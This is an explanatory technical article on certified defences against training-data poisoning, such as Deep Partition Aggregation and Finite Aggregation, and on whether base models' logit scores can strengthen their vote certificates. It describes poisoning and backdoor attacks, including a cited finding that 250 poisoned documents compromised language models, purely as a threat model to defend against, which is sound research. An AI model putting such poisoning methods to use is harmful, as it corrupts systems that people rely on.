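# Using logit scores instead of hard votes in ensembles certified against data poisoning

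## What does a certified defence against data poisoning guarantee?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters training samples so that the resulting machine learning model misbehaves, either on a few chosen inputs or on inputs in general. Large training sets are vulnerable because developers gather them from websites, users and other sources that nobody checks sample by sample. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes how an outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for a data-collecting bot to pick up, or send them directly to a service that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also plants a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

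One family of defences trains many models on separate pieces of the data and takes a majority vote. A few corrupted samples can then affect only a few votes, so the prediction provably stays the same if the majority is wide enough. The standard proof uses only each model's highest-scoring class, although a classifier computes a score for every class. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, called this wasteful and added a second round of voting that uses the scores. Whether scores can strengthen the vote without breaking the proof depends on what the proof establishes, which is easiest to see with plain voting.

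### From tests to proofs

Most defences against poisoning are empirical, meaning that their designers run known attacks against them and report how many fail. One common defence, data sanitization, filters out training samples that look anomalous. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to evade such filters, and with 3% poisoned data they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. Older attacks had failed against the same filters, so testing only those would have made the filters seem effective. Rezaei and colleagues describe the literature as something of a cat-and-mouse game.

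A certified defence comes with a theorem that covers every attack within a fixed budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The budget is the number of training samples the attacker may change. Counting it in samples rather than as a percentage of the training data matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A defender who reasons in percentages would overestimate how hard the largest model is to attack.

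Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set out the threat model that the voting defences use. The attacker may insert any samples, however unusual, and delete any samples. The size of the attack is the number of insertions plus deletions that separate the clean training set from the poisoned one (the size of their symmetric difference). Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply the method to language models and also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the architecture, dataset, training order and hyperparameters, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping them secret.

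A *base model* is one of the k classifiers in the ensemble, each trained on its own part of the training data. For a given input, it produces a *logit* for every class, an unbounded score that is higher for more favoured classes. *Softmax scores* are the exponentiated logits divided by their sum, so they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A *hard vote* is one vote for the base model's top class, regardless of the model's confidence.

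The *certified radius* of a prediction is the largest number of training-set changes that provably cannot alter the prediction. The *certified fraction* at B is the share of test samples that the ensemble provably classifies correctly under any attack of at most B changes, so at B = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, has three steps.

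1. Compute a hash of each training sample, that is, a whole number that depends only on the sample's own content. Divide it by k; the remainder decides which of the k parts the sample joins. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
2. Train one base model on each part, with no contact between them.
3. For a new input, collect the k hard votes and return the class with the most. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller index wins.

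The proof relies heavily on assigning each sample to a part by a hash of its content, because an inserted or deleted sample then changes only one part. If samples were assigned in order of arrival, a single insertion near the top of the list would move every later sample to a different part and disturb all k models. Training must also be deterministic, so that an unchanged part yields an unchanged model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples within each part and fix the random seeds. As a result, a total of r insertions and deletions can affect at most r of the k votes.

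The rest is arithmetic. Suppose class c wins with n(c) votes and a rival c′ has n(c′). The most damaging thing one altered model can do is to move its vote from c to c′, which costs the winner one vote and gives the rival one, so the distance between them shrinks by two. Define the *vote gap* as n(c) − n(c′), less 1 if the rival has the smaller index and would therefore win a tie. The winner keeps its place as long as twice the number of changes does not exceed the gap. Taking the most dangerous rival gives the certified radius:

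r = ⌊ ( n(c) − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n(c′) + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋

The bracket 1[c′ < c] equals 1 when the rival has the smaller index and 0 otherwise, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

For example, an ensemble has eleven base models and three classes, and ties go to the class listed first in the order bird, cat, dog. Seven models vote for cat, three for dog and one for bird. The gap between cat and dog is 7 − 3 = 4. The gap between cat and bird is 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, with the extra 1 subtracted because bird would win a tie. The smaller gap determines the radius, which is 4/2 = 2. Two poisoned samples can at worst bring cat and dog to five votes each, and cat wins that tie. A third could put dog ahead by six votes to four. If dog came before cat in the order, the gap between them would be 3 and the radius would be 3/2 rounded down, which is 1.

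Editing an existing image uses two units of this budget, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting the altered version. The altered version has a new hash, which may send it to a different part from the original, so one edit can change the votes of two models. The radius of 2 in the example therefore covers two insertions or two deletions, but only one edited image.

Label flips can be easier to defend against. If the hash ignores the label, a relabelled image stays in the same part and only one model is at risk, so a radius of 2 covers two flips. Levine and Feizi build a separate method on this, called SS-DPA (SS for semi-supervised). Because the attacker can change only labels, every base model can safely learn from all the images without labels, then use only the labels in its own part. Later results show that this makes a large difference to accuracy.

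### What the radius does and does not promise

A certified radius guarantees that poisoning within that radius won't change the ensemble's prediction for a test sample. That prediction can already be wrong, so the certified fraction leaves out test samples that the ensemble misclassifies.

The guarantee does not require clean training data, as Ghitu and Wicker state explicitly, because the theorem applies to any two training sets that differ by no more than the radius. A defender can therefore compute the radius on a dataset that may already contain poison. If the attacker changed no more samples than that radius, the clean dataset would have produced the same prediction. The defender cannot learn from the theorem how many samples the attacker changed.

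The radius applies to one particular input, which in a backdoor attack includes the trigger, such as a patch. If the ensemble correctly classifies the patched image with a radius of 5, five poisoned samples could not have planted that backdoor. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this protection assumes the patch alone would not fool a cleanly trained model.

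The certified fraction is also stricter than it may look, because it assumes the attacker can use the full budget to poison the training set differently for each test sample. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give an example with two test samples and a budget large enough to flip either prediction but never both. The certified fraction is 0%, yet no single poisoned training set can push accuracy below 50%. They measured the difference on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. With 50 parts and one change to the training set, the certified fraction was 67.85%, while the guaranteed accuracy over the whole test set was 68.79%. The difference is small, but one change is also the smallest possible budget.

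### Overlapping parts

Finite Aggregation, or FA, is an extension of DPA that Wang and colleagues proposed in the same work. It splits the data into k·d small buckets and copies each bucket into the training sets of d different base models. There are k·d base models, and each still gets about 1/k of the data. A poisoned sample reaches d of these models, which is the same share as in DPA, and the improvement comes from checking how those d models vote. Switching a model's vote from the winner to the rival narrows the gap between them by two votes, and switching a vote from a third class narrows it by one. A model that already votes for the rival can't narrow the gap further. FA therefore computes how much an attacker could narrow the gap by poisoning each bucket, and assumes that the poison lands in the worst buckets. In a small example from the paper, six DPA models cast three votes for cat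 and one each for dog, deer and bird, and a single poisoned sample can force a tie at two votes each. With d = 2, there are twelve models with votes in the same proportions, and each bucket in the example feeds one cat voter and one other model. The most damaging single sample then takes one vote from cat and adds two to dog, and cat still wins by five to four.

On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, FA raised the certified fraction at 10 changes from 46.44% to 50.31% and left ordinary accuracy about the same, but it required 1,600 base models instead of 50.

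### More voters, weaker voters

Each poisoned sample can narrow the gap by two votes, so even a unanimous ensemble has a radius of at most k/2. A large radius therefore needs many parts, but each extra part leaves less data for every base model. Levine and Feizi's results for DPA on CIFAR-10 show how quickly this lowers accuracy.

| Parts (k) | Images per model | Average accuracy of base models | Accuracy of ensemble | Largest possible radius | Median radius |
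|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 25 | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 125 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | 500 | none |

The median radius is the attack size at which the certified fraction falls to one half. With 1,000 parts, the ensemble gets fewer than half the test images right even without an attack, so it has no median radius. Going from 50 parts to 250 multiplies the theoretical ceiling by five but nearly halves the median radius.

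The better choice of k depends on how many changes the defence must withstand. In the DPA runs of Wang and colleagues, 50 parts gave a slightly higher certified fraction than 250 parts at a budget of 10 changes (46.44% against 44.31%), but a lower one at 20 changes (19.36% against 34.01%). At 50 changes, the smaller ensemble cannot certify anything, while the larger one still certified 13.55%. By the same ceiling, this kind of certificate against the 250 documents of the language model experiments would require at least 500 base models in near-perfect agreement.

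Harder tasks leave less room to split the data. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. A single model reached 52.53% accuracy. Splitting the data into three parts lowered this to 35.92%, and three voters can never certify more than one change. Sixteen parts gave 18.29%. Voting recovered some of the loss, since a single model trained on a sixteenth of the data reached only 10.93%. When the right class only had to be among 100 guesses, accuracy at sixteen parts fell much less, from 97.03% to 83.17%. Wang and Feizi suggest as a rule of thumb that the largest usable number of parts, k, is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of samples one model needs to reach acceptable accuracy. A developer can estimate how many samples a model needs by training a few models on small fractions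 of the data, without building a whole ensemble.

For some kinds of data, the rule gives almost no guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items where both labels and links are scarce. When the attacker can poison both, k cannot be much larger than 10, and hardly any predictions can be certified against even one change.

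The more common complaint about these ensembles is the amount of computing they need, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) repeats it. This is less of a problem for training, because each sample in DPA goes to just one model, and a model with less data can be smaller. Wang and Feizi narrowed the base networks as k grew and trained sixteen of them in 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. Prediction was still slower, taking 119 seconds for the validation set compared with 15 for the single model.

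There may be a theoretical reason why the shortage of data is hard to escape. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best available learner needs n clean samples to predict accurately, no defence with a training set of size N can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned samples. They prove this for several simplified problems, including one in which every class is Gaussian. If the conjecture holds generally, DPA with the best learner is already within a constant factor of the optimum. Better learners are then the obvious way to get larger radii, and the paper's experiments support this. With stronger data augmentation (training on automatically varied copies of the images), base models on CIFAR-10 reached the old accuracy with half the data. This let the researchers double k, which roughly doubled the tolerated attack size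 at similar certified fractions. On a traffic-sign dataset, the tolerated attack size more than tripled. SS-DPA is a more extreme example, though it certifies only against label flips. With 1,000 parts and 50 labels per model, Levine and Feizi report 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median radius of 392 flips.

A constant-factor improvement can still matter a lot, and the standard certificate misses some of it by assuming that one poisoned sample can switch any base model to any class. Real attacks need more poisoned samples than that. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with 32 poisoned images, four times the largest radius that sixteen parts could certify, and the attack succeeded 70.27% of the time on the single model but 22.51% on the ensemble. With 384 images, the rates were 98.27% and 97.25%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*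 (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption with a white-box certificate, which uses the internals of each base model to compute how many label flips it can withstand. On CIFAR-10, ten parts certified this way tolerated up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 parts under the standard certificate.

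## What information does a majority vote discard?

A hard vote records only a base model's top class. Suppose the two leading classes in an ensemble are cat and dog, with cat ahead, and one base model produces these scores for the image:

| Class | Logit | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 4.0 | 53.4% |
| Cat | 3.8 | 43.8% |
| Bird | 1.0 | 2.7% |
| Dog | −2.0 | 0.1% |

The majority vote counts this as one vote for deer, which helps neither cat nor dog. It discards the model's *ranking* of the remaining classes, which puts cat far above dog. It also discards the *score margin*, which is the model's score for the ensemble's winning class, cat, minus its score for a rival. Here the margin is 5.8 logits against dog and −0.2 against deer. The vote also discards the *flip count*, the smallest number of poisoned samples that would make the model predict a given class.

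A large margin doesn't show that a model is hard to poison. Multiplying all four logits by three after training raises the margin against dog from 5.8 to 17.4 and the softmax score for deer from 53% to 65%, but the ranking stays the same. The flip count also stays the same, because multiplying by three never changes which class comes out on top, whatever data the model trained on.

A model's output doesn't show its flip count. A model that copies its scores from the single most similar training image might produce the numbers above, and an attacker could switch it by inserting one near-duplicate with a different label. Another model might produce the same numbers by adding up small contributions from fifty images, and switching it could take several poisoned samples. The white-box certificate of Mohgaonkar and colleagues gives this count for label flips, separately for each class. In their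 experiments, the advantage of knowing the count disappears as the parts get smaller, because a single flipped label is eventually enough to switch a base model.

### Scores from models the attacker didn't reach

In DPA, an attacker who makes r insertions and deletions can corrupt the scores of at most r of the k disjointly trained models. The attacker may be able to make those models output any scores at all, but the scores of the other k − r stay exactly as they were. This follows from Levine and Feizi's proof, because an unchanged part of the training data yields an unchanged model, whose logits are unchanged along with its vote. With 15 poisoned samples and 250 models, at least 235 models keep their original scores. In FA, the share of models that keep their scores is at least as large.

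The defender doesn't know which models are intact, so a certificate has to cover the case where the attacker corrupts the r models that would do the most damage. The intact models' scores still determine how large a lead the attacker would have to overturn with those r models.

The rule for combining the scores must also limit each model's influence. If the rule averaged raw logits, one poisoned model could output a million for dog and outweigh all the others. If it instead counts only which of two classes each model scores higher, a poisoned model has one vote, as in ordinary majority voting. The model in the table would then add one vote for cat.

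### Votes for neither leading class

The loss is easy to calculate for models whose top class is neither the winner nor the runner-up. Let w be the number of such models, and let q be the share of them that score the winner above the runner-up. A two-way vote between the leading classes gives the winner qw additional votes and the runner-up (1 − q)w, so the vote gap changes by

qw − (1 − q)w = w(2q − 1)

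One poisoned sample can still narrow the gap by at most two votes, so the radius changes by about half this amount.

For example, in an ensemble of 250 base models, suppose 100 vote for the winner, 70 for the runner-up and 80 for other classes. If ties go to the winner, the gap of 30 gives a radius of 15. If 60% of the other 80 models score the winner above the runner-up, the two-way vote is 148 to 102. That gap of 46 would allow a radius of 23 if the two-way vote were the only constraint. The radius might be smaller because the attacker could also try to change which two classes reach the final vote, and the certificate for Run-Off Election has to cover that as well.

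The same ensemble gives very different results for other values of q:

| Share preferring the winner (q) | Two-way vote | Gap | Radius allowed by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 180 to 70 | 110 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 148 to 102 | 46 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 140 to 110 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 132 to 118 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 124 to 126 | −2 | none, because the prediction changes |

When q is below one half, the change is negative and the two-way vote certifies less than the majority vote did. At q = 0.3, the two-way vote reverses the prediction, which corrects an error if the runner-up was the right class and introduces one if the winner was right. A defender can compute q from the logits for each input without knowing the true label, but can't tell from q alone whether the reversal corrected an error or introduced one.

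The potential gain depends on how often the base models disagree. With 250 parts on CIFAR-10, DPA has a base accuracy of 35.17%, so on average about 88 models vote for the correct class and 162 vote for wrong classes. Unless nearly all of those 162 votes go to the same wrong class, many go to neither of the top two classes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 1,200 parts gave a base accuracy of 76.97%, which leaves about 276 wrong votes. But SS-DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts had a base accuracy of 89.06%, so only five or six models are wrong on average and a second round can recover very little.

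Rezaei and colleagues call majority voting wasteful because it discards information from the models that voted outside the top two classes. They acknowledge that a model that picked neither leading class may be a poor judge of which is better. But they argue that choosing between two classes is easier than choosing among all of them, and that the extra information makes the attacker's task harder even if it is less reliable.

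The first reply is reasonable, but the w models are not a random sample. Whenever the winner is the correct class, all of them have misclassified the image, so their usual accuracy at telling two classes apart may overstate how well they do on this image.

The second reply holds only if q is above one half, because extra votes make the attacker's task harder only when they tend to favour the winner. If the 80 models in the example chose independently at random, they would leave the gap unchanged on average, though they would typically shift it by around nine votes in either direction for any one image. The results of Rezaei and colleagues suggest that extra votes often favour the winner, since the two-round vote raised the certified fraction in most of their experiments, especially at larger budgets. It also slightly lowered accuracy without an attack, which they attribute to including models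 that are inaccurate on the given sample.

### How reliable are scores from very small training sets?

Unreliable scores can't invalidate a certificate, because the proof requires only that a model produce the same scores when the attack leaves its training data unchanged. Bad scores can still make the certified radius smaller or the prediction wrong, so their quality matters when each model is trained on only a few hundred images.

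Most of the relevant evidence concerns *calibration*. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

*Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2023) notes "surprisingly little work on calibration" for small datasets. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) report calibration errors for image classifiers trained from scratch with the standard loss. On CIFAR-10, cutting the training set from 5,000 images to 2,000 raised the calibration error from 7.82% to 14.82%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 15.14% to 28.34%. A CIFAR-10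 part has only 1,000 images in a 50-model ensemble and 200 in a 250-model ensemble, so the base models of a large ensemble may well be worse calibrated than any of these classifiers.

Other studies don't all show the same trend. *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) reports that larger training sets consistently lowered the error rate and the calibration error within each type of model. But in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a fine-tuned text classifier had its highest calibration error, 9.6%, with a tenth of the training data and its lowest, 4.1%, with a fifth. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with a twentieth of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it. That classifier started from a pretrained model, and its training procedure adjusted its scores using held-out data, so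 it is weaker evidence about base models trained from scratch.

Networks trained on small parts of the data may be poorly calibrated. According to *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), neural networks are usually well calibrated on their training data, even when they make many errors on it. Poor calibration on new data then comes mainly from the difference between training and test behaviour, which can be large for a network with only 200 training images. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) describes how excess confidence can build up. Once a network separates its training classes perfectly, further training can keep enlarging the margins, which raises softmax confidence even if the network classifies no more test images correctly.

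Overconfidence affects margins more than rankings. Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained networks on subsets of several image datasets, including an ImageNet subset with about 2.3 images per class. In runs where a network memorised its training data, its loss on held-out images grew much worse while its error rate barely moved. They concluded that the networks were mainly becoming "unduly confident" rather than learning worse decision boundaries. Dividing all the logits by a single positive number, called a temperature, corrected the overconfidence. This can't change the order of the classes, so a vote between two classes gives the same result before and after the correction, although an average of softmax scores may not.

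Temperature scaling is also awkward to use in these ensembles. Bornschein and colleagues usually set aside 10% of the data to choose the temperature, which would be only 20 images for a part of 200. Zhan and colleagues avoided the technique because their training sets were too small to hold out enough data. Pooling the held-out images of all the base models would give a larger calibration set, but one poisoned image in it could then alter every model's scores. To avoid this, the defender would need a separate set known to be clean.

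Changing how the base models train is more compatible with the proof, because the proof works for any deterministic training procedure. Zhan and colleagues modified the loss so that raising a model's confidence in a class uniformly across a batch of images does not reduce it. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the calibration error from 14.82% to 10.64% and raised accuracy from 72.51% to 76.61%. Muttenthaler and colleagues instead trained models on small sets of images, where the task is to identify the class that two of the images share. Averaged over the training-set sizes they tried on CIFAR-10, the mismatch between the models' uncertainty and their loss fell from 0.330 to 0.116.

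Still, none of these calibration errors measures whether a model orders two lower-ranked classes correctly, which is what a two-way vote needs. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the most common form of calibration considers only the top class, and that a classifier can satisfy it while its full set of probabilities is wrong. For the model in the opening example, the expected calibration error would use the 53.4% for deer but not the order of cat and dog.

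*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) checks the second and third choices of image classifiers against a set of acceptable labels for each image. These choices were much less accurate than the first but far better than chance, even though the classifiers had learned from only one label per image. Similarities between classes seem to make the lower-ranked choices somewhat informative. However, those classifiers were trained on the full ImageNet training set of more than a million images, and a base model with 200 images may learn far fewer of these similarities.

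## Can the base models' scores simply be averaged?

The simplest way to use scores is to average each class's score over all k base models and predict the class with the highest average. This uses every model's score for every class and needs no second round of voting. Whether the prediction can be certified depends on how far a single model can move the average.

### Raw logits

An average of raw logits has a certified radius of 0 on every input, because a single poisoned model can outweigh all the others. Suppose 249 of 250 base models score cat 10 logits above dog, which puts cat 2,490 ahead in total. If one poisoned sample makes the last model score dog 3,000 above cat, the ensemble predicts dog. Adding models or widening their margins only raises the margin the poisoned model needs.

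An attacker who inserts a training image affects the model's logits only through training, and ordinary training may never produce a gap of 3,000. But for a certificate, the defender would have to prove a limit on the logits that training can produce from any data, and that limit would have to be small compared with the ensemble's lead.

Attacks on related systems suggest that inflated scores are also a practical problem. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) studied adversarial patches, which are small regions of a test image that an attacker overwrites. Many image classifiers in effect average scores computed for different regions of the image. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong regional predictions from 15.3% to 56.4%, yet 99.1% of the final predictions were wrong. The researchers found that patches tend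 to create extremely large scores for the wrong class, which dominate the average.

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in ensembles whose members may return corrupted outputs. It tests CoPur, an earlier defence that tries to repair the logits before combining them. When one corrupted member out of 17 reversed the sign of its logits and multiplied them by 16, CoPur's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to chance.

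### A certificate for bounded scores

Softmax scores can't grow in this way, because they lie between 0 and 1. Let m_i be the winner's softmax score minus a given rival's in base model i. At worst, a poisoned model gives the rival 1 and the winner 0, a margin of −1. Poisoning model i therefore lowers the sum of the margins by at most m_i + 1.

In DPA, r changes to the training set reach at most r models, and the most damaging ones to reach are those with the largest margins. The prediction is therefore safe from r changes if, for every rival,

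m_1 + m_2 + … + m_k > the sum of the r largest values of (m_i + 1)

Subtracting the r largest margins from both sides leaves a simpler condition, that the k − r smallest margins must add up to more than r. The certified radius is the largest r that meets this condition for every rival. If the winner has the smaller index and so wins ties, the sum only needs to be at least r.

This is derived from Levine and Feizi's counting argument and is not a published theorem about data poisoning. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) contains an inequality of the same form for image patches, with image regions in place of base models.

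Hard voting is the special case of averaging in which each model gives 1 to its top class and 0 to all others. A model's margin is then 1 if it votes for the winner c, −1 if it votes for the rival c′, and 0 otherwise, so the margins add up to the difference in votes, n(c) − n(c′). An attacker who poisons r models does the most damage by choosing ones that voted for c, since changing each of those votes to c′ lowers the sum by 2. The test therefore becomes n(c) − n(c′) > 2r, with equality allowed when c wins ties, which is the DPA certificate.

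The argument also extends to FA, where d models train on each bucket of data. Poisoning a bucket lowers the sum of the margins by at most the sum of m_i + 1 over those d models, so the sum of the margins must exceed the total of the r largest such bounds.

### Two examples

Consider two ensembles of five models and two classes:

| Ensemble | Margins for the winner | Votes | Radius from votes | Radius from scores |
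|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident majority | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.1, −0.1 | 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hesitant but unanimous | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5 to 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the first ensemble, switching one vote reverses the majority. But the margins add up to 2.5, and poisoning one of the confident models lowers that sum by only 1.9, so one change does not reverse the average. Two changes lower the sum by 3.8 and could reverse the average.

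In the second ensemble, the winner keeps a three-to-two majority even after two votes are switched. But the margins add up to only 1.0, and poisoning any one model can lower that total by 1.2, because a single model that is certain of the rival outweighs four that slightly prefer the winner.

Neither averaging nor hard voting always gives the larger certified radius. Suppose there are two classes, and consider the models that the attacker leaves alone. With softmax scores, each model that supports the winner contributes m_i instead of 1, which weakens the winner, but each model that supports the rival counts against the winner by less than a full vote. Averaging gives the larger radius when the total reduction in opposition to the winner exceeds the total reduction in support for it.

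Averaging can certify a much smaller radius than hard votes when the models agree with low confidence. If all k models have the same margin m, the averaging certificate requires r to be below km/(1 + m). For 250 models, that gives a radius of 118 at a margin of 0.9, 83 at 0.5 and 41 at 0.2. Hard votes would give 125 in all three cases if the winner also wins ties. Averaging can't exceed k/2 either, because no margin is above 1.

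Averaging may have another advantage when there are more than two classes. In a softmax average, the model from the earlier example that put deer first adds 0.437 to cat's lead over dog. Poisoning that model can reduce the lead by 1.437, compared with 1 under hard votes, but the attacker usually has more damaging models to choose from.

These results also make it hard to predict how better calibration would affect the certified radius. An overconfident network has softmax margins close to 1, 0 or −1, so averaging its scores is almost the same as counting its vote. Better calibration brings many of those margins closer to 0. The radius grows if this mostly affects models that voted against the winning class, and shrinks if it mostly affects models that voted for it.

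### Temperature

The temperature that divides the logits controls how much the average differs from a vote. As the temperature approaches 0, each model's top class gets a score close to 1 and the average becomes a majority vote. As the temperature rises, the softmax scores become nearly equal and their differences become proportional to the differences between logits. The ensemble then makes the same predictions as an average of raw logits, and its certified radius falls to 0.

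If the margins in the two examples come from a temperature of 1, the same logits give these radii at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Confident majority | Hesitant but unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 2 |

At a temperature of 0.2, averaging matches the better rule in both cases. The hesitant models' margins rise from 0.2 to 0.77, enough to survive two changes. In the other ensemble, the dissenters' margins fall only from −0.1 to −0.46, so the three confident models still outweigh them after one change. At a temperature of 0.05, the dissenters are nearly as certain as the other models, so the winner no longer benefits from their low confidence.

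However, the same temperature has to be used for every test image, and the best value depends on how the logits are spread. Averaging can also change the prediction. If three models score cat 0.1 above dog and two score dog 0.9 above cat, cat wins the vote, but dog has the higher average score.

The defender also cannot pick the temperature that gives the largest radius for each test image. The certificate's proof holds only if the rule stays the same under attack, and poisoned models could change which temperature the defender picks.

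### Clipping, trimming and medians

Clipping is another way to bound the scores. The defender replaces any logit above B with B and any below −B with −B. A poisoned model's margin is then at least −2B, so the same certificate holds, with poisoning lowering model i's margin by at most m_i + 2B.

Adding the same number to all of a model's logits leaves its softmax scores unchanged but can change its clipped logits. If a model adds 100 to every logit and the limit is 50, clipping sets them all to 50, so its scores no longer favor any class. Subtracting each model's average logit from its logits before clipping prevents this.

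Clipping can also lower accuracy. Xiang and colleagues tested it on BagNet-17, a network that scores regions of 17 by 17 pixels separately. Setting negative logits to zero only lowered its accuracy on ImageNette from 95.9% to 95.5%. Capping positive logits as well lowered it to 92.3% with a cap of 15 and to 87.9% with a cap of 5. A standard ResNet-50 lost only 0.6 points under the tightest cap. Xiang and colleagues explain that few small regions show enough of an object to recognise it, so those few need large logits to outweigh the rest. Base models trained on tiny parts of the data could have the same problem if only a few of them recognise a difficult image.

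A trimmed mean discards extreme scores instead of limiting them. For each class, it drops the f highest and f lowest scores and averages the rest. If the attacker controls at most f models, any poisoned score that remains lies between two scores from intact models. This protects even raw logits, provided the models' logits are on a common scale.

The median is the extreme case, in which only the middle score remains. With two classes and an odd number of models, the median margin is positive exactly when more than half of the margins are positive. Each positive margin is a hard vote for the winner, so the sign of the median margin gives the majority vote. The sizes of the margins don't affect the result, so taking the median recovers none of the information that voting discards.

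The certificate for a two-class trimmed mean is also easy to compute. The defender replaces the r largest margins by −1, recomputes the trimmed mean and checks that it is still positive. Applied to the two examples, this gives:

| Rule | Confident majority | Hesitant but unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one score at each end | 1 | 1 |
| Median, or majority vote | 0 | 2 |

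With more classes, trimming happens separately for each class, so it may drop different models for cat and dog. A safe certificate can assume the attacker sets the winner's r highest scores to 0 and the rival's r lowest scores to 1, even if those scores belong to different models. This assumption may overstate the attacker's power and so understate the radius.

Taking the median of each class's scores can also lead to wrong predictions without any attack when there are many classes. If 40% of the models confidently choose the right class and the rest are split among the other classes, the right class wins the vote easily, but its median score may be close to zero. This could happen often with 250 parts on CIFAR-10, where DPA's base models are right only about a third of the time.

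Dhasade and colleagues prove a general guarantee for the trimmed mean. For a given input, let σ be the standard deviation of the uncorrupted models' softmax scores, taken for the class on which they disagree most. With n models and f corrupted outputs, the trimmed mean makes the same prediction as the uncorrupted average if the average's margin between its top two classes is greater than

2 ( √(κn / (n − f)) + √(f / (n − f)) ) σ, where κ = (6f / (n − 2f)) · (1 + f / (n − 2f))

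The guarantee is strong when the models agree, because σ is then close to 0 and a small margin is enough. It weakens quickly when they disagree, since the margin must be about 5.6 times σ for 17 models and 4 corruptions.

Suppose 14 of the 17 models give the winner 0.95 in a two-class problem and the other three give it 0.05. The average margin is 0.58 and σ is 0.34, so the theorem can't certify the prediction against even one corruption. But the trimmed mean still favors the winner when four margins are replaced by −1, and the plain average withstands five corruptions by the bounded-score test. The theorem helps show which properties of an ensemble matter, but a defender who has the individual scores can certify predictions against many more corruptions by direct calculation.

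### The precedent from image patches

Defences against image patch attacks used bounded scores and similar certificates several years ago. They rely on networks whose local scores each depend on only a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of scores. The regions correspond to DPA's base models, although the attack alters the test image, not the training data.

Xiang and colleagues describe Clipped BagNet as passing each local logit u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which turns a logit of 20 into 0 and a logit of 40 into 0.76. Every output lies between −1 and 1, so k corrupted logits can contribute at most 2k to a rival's lead. If the predicted class leads by more than 2k in the unaffected regions, the prediction is certified. This is the same as the bounded-score certificate, except that scores range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

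For each class, PatchGuard sets negative scores to zero and leaves out the window of neighbouring regions with the highest total score. This window is either the corrupted one or one with a total at least as high, so removing it takes away at least as much as the attacker added. An attacker therefore can't raise a class's remaining total above what the untouched regions gave it, even when logits have no upper limit.

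Xiang and colleagues compared three kinds of regional score within PatchGuard: raw logits, confidences (softmax scores) and predictions (hard votes). They used two networks, BagNet-17 and DS-ResNet, which classifies bands of the image one at a time. The certified accuracies on ImageNette were:

| Network | Patch size | Logits | Confidences | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 1% of pixels | 89.0% | 80.5% | 77.3% |
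| BagNet-17 | 3% of pixels | 83.0% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| DS-ResNet | 1% of pixels | 76.9% | 83.1% | 82.5% |
| DS-ResNet | 3% of pixels | 61.6% | 76.8% | 76.4% |

Logits were best for BagNet-17 and worst for DS-ResNet. The researchers attribute this to training, because BagNet learns from the average of its local logits, whereas DS-ResNet learns to classify each band by itself. DPA's base models are more like DS-ResNet, since each learns separately. For DS-ResNet, softmax scores improved on hard votes by only about half a percentage point.

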